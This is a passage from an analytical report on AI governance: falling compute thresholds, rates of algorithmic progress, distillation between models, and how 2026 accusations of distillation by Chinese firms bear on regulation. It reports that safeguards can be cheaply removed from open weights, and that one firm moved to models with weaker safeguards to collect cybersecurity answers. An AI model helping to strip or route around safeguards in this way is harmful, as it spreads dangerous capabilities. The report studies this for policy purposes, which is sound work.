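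Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to weaken for several reasons. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams with access to the weights can remove safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to people who fight disease. They still present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and suggest releasing new models in stages so that society has time to adjust.

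Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues observe that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most. They conclude that governments should invest urgently in resilience, but few public programmes finish in a few months. They admit that American governments have a poor record on resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order. Relying on adaptation is also risky if governments can't do this work.

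Pilz and colleagues are more open to restriction. They think governments may have to limit the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers and should prepare the means early, possibly including a halt to particular areas of research. They concede that complete control may never be possible. Restriction is most valuable where defences take longest to build, as they may in biology, but it also has to last longer there, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

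The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for months or years before comparable ones become freely available. She has found that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. Many of them are at least as worried about AI takeover as about misuse. Her argument does not apply to takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

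Toner, Pilz and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan all support screening DNA orders. Screening restricts access to a physical ingredient that an attacker needs, so it works no matter how little compute the attacker's model took to train. The case for a low compute threshold is weaker where such a control is available and effective.

### Old models and hidden ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown are mainly concerned with new training runs getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery's 2024 Cambridge master's dissertation, also considers models that already exist. He argues that regulators have relied on a "Big Compute" picture, in which a few visible companies train powerful models on large clusters and keep the weights private. He expected five developments, abbreviated as SHADOW, to undermine this picture. Small models need little compute. Hidden models escape oversight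 because they fall below a threshold, go unreported or come from another country. Augmented models gain abilities after training through better prompts or cheap fine-tuning. Decentralised processes spread the work across many sites, and anyone can download open-weight models.

Augmentation means that a regulator has to keep track of older models as well as new ones. Kembery prefers the image of a high-water mark to that of a frontier, because the models below it remain available. Someone may discover a technique that makes an old, apparently harmless model dangerous, and nobody can recall the copies. A floor can therefore drop suddenly for everyone who already has the model, with no new training run for a regulator to notice.

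He suggests governing three things besides large clusters. Developers would give researchers different levels of access to a model depending on their needs. Marketplaces that rent out scattered chips would ask customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute to identify themselves. Companies and websites would limit the circulation of what he calls capability keys, information that unlocks a model's abilities with little further computation.

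The evidence for these developments was uneven when he wrote. Akash, a decentralised marketplace, offered 85 A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company had about 5,400. Running all 85 for a year would yield less than 10²⁴ FLOP, far too little to train a leading language model but enough to train the first AlphaFold several thousand times. Even a tiny marketplace might therefore matter to someone worried about specialised biological models.

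Kembery is most doubtful about controlling information. In about two minutes he found a Hugging Face post explaining how to defeat Glaze, a tool that protects artists' work from imitation by AI. He concludes that once capability keys are circulating, governing them responsibly would be extremely difficult. He therefore recommends more caution over irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights, which puts much of the responsibility back on the few frontier developers.

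## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

Better training methods lower a capability floor every year, even when nobody finds a new use for an old model. Barnett's range, a three- to sixtyfold fall each year, draws on studies that measured different things. A regulator who relies on the wrong one could misjudge by several years how long a threshold will remain useful.

### Where the gains come from

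A method that reaches the same capability with a quarter of the training compute is four times as efficient. Some gains come from the network's design, or architecture. Older language models were often LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage at once and learns more from each operation. Other gains come from the training recipe. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that training data should grow as fast as the model, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling.

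Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute algorithmic changes save by training small models and swapping one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold.

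Better data may matter more than better model design. GPT-2, from 2019, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words). By 2025 the best public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared these changes with the changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a recent open model. The data changes seem to have helped more, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data engineering.

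Post-training adds further gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching a model to reason at length before it answers improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Such models use more compute to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt that architecture accounts for most algorithmic progress. Its author, Anson Ho, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", because the usual term hides the contribution of data.

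### Three ways to estimate the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and other researchers, is the source of the familiar threefold figure. The method starts from a scaling law for loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and his co-authors assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data than it really had. They replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the year, and fitted the growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to threefold a year.

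That figure covers pretraining only. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. He notes a critic's argument that the assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

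C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can keep C constant while ln F falls by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The team estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that shared one recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

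The calculation depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall in the compute needed, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. With the uncertainty within each generation included, k ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) more directly estimates catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a leading model already has. Its author, Aaron Scher, used a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then drew a line through those records to find the yearly fall. The median across scores was 16-fold. A mean weighted by Scher's own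 judgement of which scores had the best data was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, record-low compute | Models that matched an earlier capability | 10× | 2–400× |
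| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | see below |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | see below |

Scher gives no formal range for his two results. His overall judgement, which also draws on earlier studies, is twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap is real, because Scher's models date from years when post-training improved quickly, while the 2024 study excluded post-training. Catching up may also be easier than leading, since a follower knows the goal is reachable and may know how the leader got there.

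The catch-up figures partly reflect distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The compute count for a distilled model normally leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis where they could identify them, but developers often don't disclose distillation. Scher kept them in, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones unless someone stops them. This choice doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two estimates, because Ho and colleagues' estimate fell only from about sixfold to about fivefold when they put the distilled models back.

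Two other problems inflate the catch-up figures. Looking for the lowest compute at each score tends to pick out models whose compute has been underestimated. The comparison can also start from an inefficient model. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one score, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. That difference did not come from a large improvement invented during the week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer number.

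Developers may also have trained newer models on the kinds of questions in the index, and many newer models use more compute on each answer, which Scher did not count. He compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba to check his result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. It also cost more to run, because it wrote much longer answers. But the two models were about equally capable before post-training, so the longer answers don't explain the saving in training compute.

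A critic who commented on Scher's post called his method unreliable but made a similar forecast. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that in September 2026, a model with a similar score could be trained with as little as 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenfold reduction, but thought the score would overstate how far such models had really caught up.

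The falling price of using models points to lower rates of progress. Scher cites a finding that the cost of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold among open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the eight-month halving time and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that they agree closely. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because one figure is for pretraining, another is for the price of using a model, and the last is a guess.

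Ho's own guess, counting all stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The right figure for a floor also depends on how a developer would build the model. The catch-up figures apply when stronger models exist to learn from or copy. The threefold and sixfold figures are closer to training from scratch, although some of the models behind the sixfold figure were probably trained using undisclosed teacher models.

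### From a rate to a date

The formula for the lag between large and small spenders also dates the fall of a floor. If a capability needs F₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, the floor reaches a budget of B FLOP after t years, where

t = ln(F₀/B) / ln(g).

The table starts from a floor of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows when the floor would fall to 10²⁴, the cap that Scher and colleagues proposed for an international agreement, and to 10²³, which ten A100 chips could perform in a year at their rated speed.

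| Yearly fall in compute | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 10²³ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A twentyfold difference in the rate of progress makes less than a fourfold difference in how long the floor takes to fall, because that time depends on the logarithm of the rate. The uncertainty within a single estimate can matter more. At the upper end of the sixfold estimate's range, the floor falls to 10²³ FLOP in under two years, and at the lower end it never does.

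If the budget B, the number of operations a group can afford, also grows by a factor of h a year, g in the formula becomes g × h. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year and chips that deliver 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, a group with a fixed sum of money would wait about 5.1 years instead of 6.3.

The formula covers only people who train their own models. It also requires a value for F₀, but the smallest known run gives only an upper limit, so the true date may be earlier than the formula gives. The rates come from general tests, and the compute needed for a skill such as planning a cyberattack may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed to reach a given average score in mathematics and coding.

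The rate of progress may also not be the same for small runs as for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period could be only about twentyfold.

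If later improvements follow this pattern, the floor will fall more slowly as it gets lower, and the dates in the table are too early. A method that makes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP ten times as efficient might do much less for one of 10²³. However, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the curves are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude with no data. The 2024 study found almost no sign of this effect in the published record. Ho and colleagues thought it was possible but had too few models to test it.

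The same work shows that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A regulator should therefore measure the fall in required compute from the methods in use when a capability first appears, because a rate calculated from an older method may include gains that everyone already has.

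Progress is also uneven. If a few large changes account for most of the gains, a floor may barely move for years and then drop quickly. A regulator relying on the average rate would overestimate the decline in the first period and underestimate it in the second.

### Whether limits on compute would slow the fall

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that lowers the floor. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

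Many algorithmic improvements took little compute to find. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Testing them could still require many chips. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

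He counted only the compute that researchers reported for successful work, which leaves out failed experiments, later trials at larger scale, and discoveries that companies have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap could have been more careful with their experiments, so some of the excluded half might still have been possible.

The compute used to develop an algorithmic improvement rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine improvements that needed almost no operations. If that growth continued, the median in 2028 would be around 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level might then slow research, even though it would be ten to a hundred times smaller than the compute used to train leading models in 2025.

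The count treats every improvement as equally valuable, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken Barnett's conclusion on this point. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its benefit appeared only in much larger runs. If other important ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, a cap on compute would make them harder to notice as well as to use. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, whether from regulation or a chip shortage, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

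Both could be right about different kinds of progress. A cap would probably do most to slow the methods that help large runs. Barnett warns that it might also push researchers towards ideas that take few resources to develop and suit systems that need less training compute. That would be a bad result for someone worried about misuse, since the frontier would slow while the floor kept falling.

### Whether AI research assistants would speed it up

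If AI systems take over the work of finding better methods, the past rate of progress may be a poor guide to the future rate. Suppose efficiency A is proportional to Rʳ, where R is accumulated research effort and r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling R doubles efficiency. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of R is then proportional to Rʳ⁻¹, which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

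Epoch AI's Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on efficiency improving threefold a year. Using his own guess of tenfold instead would raise those estimates and make runaway progress look more likely. But they are calculated as if research produced all of the gain. If part of it came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs, automated researchers with no additional training compute would achieve less than the estimates imply.

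In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have no further effect until developers had accumulated more chips. The model is deliberately extreme, but the paper treats it as established that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs.

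Data could be another obstacle, because AI systems may need millions of recorded examples of people doing each kind of job, and collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong bottlenecks and concludes that a lack of data would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

These arguments rest on models and past trends, and they leave a wide range of outcomes open. Ho now thinks runaway progress is less likely than he did before he looked into the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year of AI taking over the research. If gains that large applied to small runs as well as large ones, a floor of 10²⁶ FLOP would drop to 10²¹ within that year, and any threshold set in law would be useless before the legislature could change it.

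Whether efficiency gains would apply to small runs depends on what the automated researchers discover. If they mostly found designs that work best at enormous scale, the leading companies would benefit most. If they mostly improved training data, for example by writing better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, small developers could benefit too once the data or the method for making it spread.

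### Advancing without larger runs

Even if algorithmic progress does not accelerate, the performance effect lets leading developers keep improving their models without larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at a fixed amount of training compute rises by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 points a year in total. By this estimate, slightly more than half of recent progress would have continued if training runs had stopped growing. GPT-5 scores about one point higher than the original GPT-4, a gain that better methods alone could produce in about three and a half years.

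Ho observes in his Epoch AI article that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the gains more to better data than to scale. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is consistent with this.

Suppose a government capped every run at 10²⁵ FLOP and training methods kept getting six times more efficient each year at all scales. After two years, a company at the cap could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. A smaller developer with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP could train a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

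## How distillation and released weights pass capabilities on

Better training methods lower a capability floor over years, but copying from an existing model can lower it within weeks. A small developer can train on a stronger model's answers, or download a finished model and modify it. Either way, the developer benefits from a large training run that someone else paid for.

### How a student learns from a teacher

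In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to questions or tasks, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, and trains another model to respond the same way. The strong model is called the teacher and the other the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distill their own models to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions.

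How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the developer can see. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A developer who has the teacher's weights can record all of these probabilities and train the student to match them by minimising the loss

L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log[pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)],

where pₜ(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the student's probability for the same token. The loss is zero when the two models agree everywhere.

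A customer of a paid service usually receives only the text. The student then learns to predict that text, and the loss is

L = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote. With enough samples, this pushes the student towards the same probabilities, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, but each sample carries less information. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The first method shows the student all three numbers at once. The second shows it one word at a time, so it needs many examples to learn the split.

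Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper about matching a model's output probabilities, and suggests that "synthetic data" better describes training on purchased answers. Training on purchased answers matters more for policy, because a company that keeps its weights private still sells its model's answers to anyone with an account.

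A stronger model can help train a weaker one in ways besides answering questions. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using the stronger model to write practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The reasoning behind an answer is especially valuable for distillation, so many American companies now hide it from customers.

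### What the student gains and loses

The best-documented example dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek then fine-tuned several existing open models on these solutions, without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

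| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Harder skills and broad knowledge decline first as the student shrinks. R1 stores many more parameters than it uses for each token (its active parameters), so the 32B student saves far more memory than computation.

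Fine-tuning a student takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over that data with a 32-billion-parameter student needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or four weeks on a single A100 at its rated speed. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five thousand times as much. The comparison leaves out the compute Alibaba used to pretrain the Qwen model, but a developer who downloads that model doesn't need to repeat the pretraining.

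Overall, Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but less than ten. It calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

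Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. On MATH alone, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude, compared with a several-fold cut on GPQA. This matters for misuse because an attacker may need only one skill. It is uncertain which pattern a dangerous skill would follow. Helping a novice through a long biological procedure probably takes the kind of broad knowledge that small students lose, while some cyberattacks may depend more on practised routines.

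Distillation can also weaken a model in ways that ordinary scores don't show. *Distilled Pretraining* found that models distilled during pretraining gained more from extra computation during use, but were worse at learning a pattern from examples in the prompt.

### Starting from someone else's weights

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own chips to add a skill or remove the developer's safeguards.

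R1 shows how much distillation and released weights can reduce the compute a newcomer needs. Training a similar model from scratch took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning a downloaded Qwen model on R1's solutions takes less than 10²¹ FLOP and produces a somewhat weaker model. Downloading R1 itself takes no training compute.

Models with released weights have trailed the best private ones by an average of about four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so they may favour its model.

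Few individuals could run a model that large, because even at half a byte per parameter it would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. But someone with access to those chips could distil it into a 32-billion-parameter student that fits on one chip, then publish the student. Open weights also let the student learn from the teacher's full probabilities, which is the more informative method. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have sometimes learned more from a smaller one.

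### The 2026 allegations

American companies had accused Chinese competitors of distillation before 2026. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

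Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its response. Anthropic's September follow-up, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
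| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no number given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

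The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Intermediaries that resell access to a model can log the conversations and sell the logs. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, such purchases are harder to stop than direct requests because the buyer never contacts the company that made the model.

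These figures are not counts of training examples. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's requests were for cleaning up data it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but they rest largely on its own records, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The US government endorsed the main accusation in September. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as "the core" of the companies' AI strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry,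 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the accusations by the time TechRadar reported on a State Department cable about the companies. On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

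Whether the copying was fair has little bearing on whether it spread dangerous capabilities, though the part of this reply about fairness has some merit. Computer Weekly notes that the American companies are also accused of training on other people's data without permission.

### How much the copying helped

CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February allegation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even if the three companies had split these equally, each share would exceed the roughly 6.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the real shares were very unequal. If all exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax collected roughly 20 to 50 times as much data as R1's fine-tuning set contained, and DeepSeek, with about 1% of the exchanges, collected less than that set.

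CNAS acknowledges that nobody can cleanly measure the benefit of distillation. Doing so would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. CNAS argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that Chinese developers depend on it.

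Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking. He says that answers from a frontier model help most at the start of post-training, especially on subjects new to the student model, but that developers then have to do a lot of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation gives reasoning models a good start but doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese companies much.

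In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Lambert thinks Fable 5 is too recent to have had much influence on Kimi K3, and according to Anthropic's September account, the Moonshot requests went mostly to its Opus models. Both points weaken the claim about Fable, though Moonshot may still have learned a good deal from Opus.

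Even a modest benefit from distillation matters for a capability floor. If distillation cuts the required compute to a third, it moves the floor as far as a year of algorithmic progress at the lowest published central estimate. The two gains overlap, because some measurements of algorithmic progress already include distilled models.

Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also says that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer. The first claim is plausible, since general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the effect is. If it is large, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep dangerous skills from spreading.

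Safeguards seem to make it harder to copy dangerous skills directly. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. One developer's safeguards therefore protect a skill only until someone finds a comparable model with weaker ones.

### Whose compute counts

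When applying a compute threshold to a distilled model, a regulator can count only the compute used to train the student, add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, or add the compute that trained the teacher.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute from activities such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards a model's total. It does not mention the teacher model's own training, and it leaves it to the European Commission's guidelines whether a developer must count the compute another company used to answer its requests.

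Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate the answers would rarely change the result. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so R1 could generate 4 billion tokens with about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate 400 billion tokens, which is 3% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would put every student of a frontier model over the threshold, including a shop's chatbot fine-tuned on a few hundred answers. Developers often wouldn't know what figure to add, because companies rarely publish their training compute and datasets of model answers circulate freely. Student models also go on to teach other models. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can learn from that company's models.

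The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, provided that the compute cost more than $5 million. The state has since amended the Act, and the clause may not have survived. The minimum protects small projects, but it also limits which distilled models the clause can cover. By a rough estimate, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers costs under $1,000 at 2024 rental prices.

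Regulators would struggle to enforce any of these rules because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, reported compute lacks independent checks, including compute used for distillation and fine-tuning.

American proposals focus instead on how the developer obtained the teacher model's answers. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defends open distillation but condemns the covert kind. This distinction is suited to protecting trade secrets and the American lead over China, but it does little against misuse, because a student model that learned lawfully from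 an open-weight teacher can be just as dangerous as one trained on stolen answers.

### What a ceiling does to the supply of teachers

Distillation is a reason for people worried about misuse to support a frontier ceiling. If a cap stops the leaders from training a model with a dangerous ability, followers have no teacher model to distill it from, and the capability floor will probably fall more slowly.

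A compute cap has to take effect before anyone trains a model whose dangerous capabilities could be distilled into other models. After that, the developer can limit distillation by keeping the model private. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. That protection lasts only until someone steals or publishes the weights.

A pause by leading developers can also help followers catch up if the newest models stay on sale. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model to train its successors, The National reports. Followers could spend that time distilling the same model. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation and stronger protection for model weights, and the delay would be much less useful without them.

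A threshold on the student's training run is a poor substitute for these measures. Even the strict cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed is more than a thousand times the compute needed to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter student. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover any project that uses one A100 for a month, and it would still miss everyone who downloads a finished model.

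## How compute spent on running a model replaces compute spent on training it

Someone who downloads a finished model can improve its performance without further training by using more compute each time they run it. Researchers call this inference scaling. A rule that counts only training compute can therefore miss some of what makes a model dangerous.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

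The simplest method is to let a model write more before it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working, notices some of its mistakes and changes its approach. A user can also ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer, or split a large task among several copies of the model.

Repeated attempts help most when it is cheap to check the answers. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

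1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

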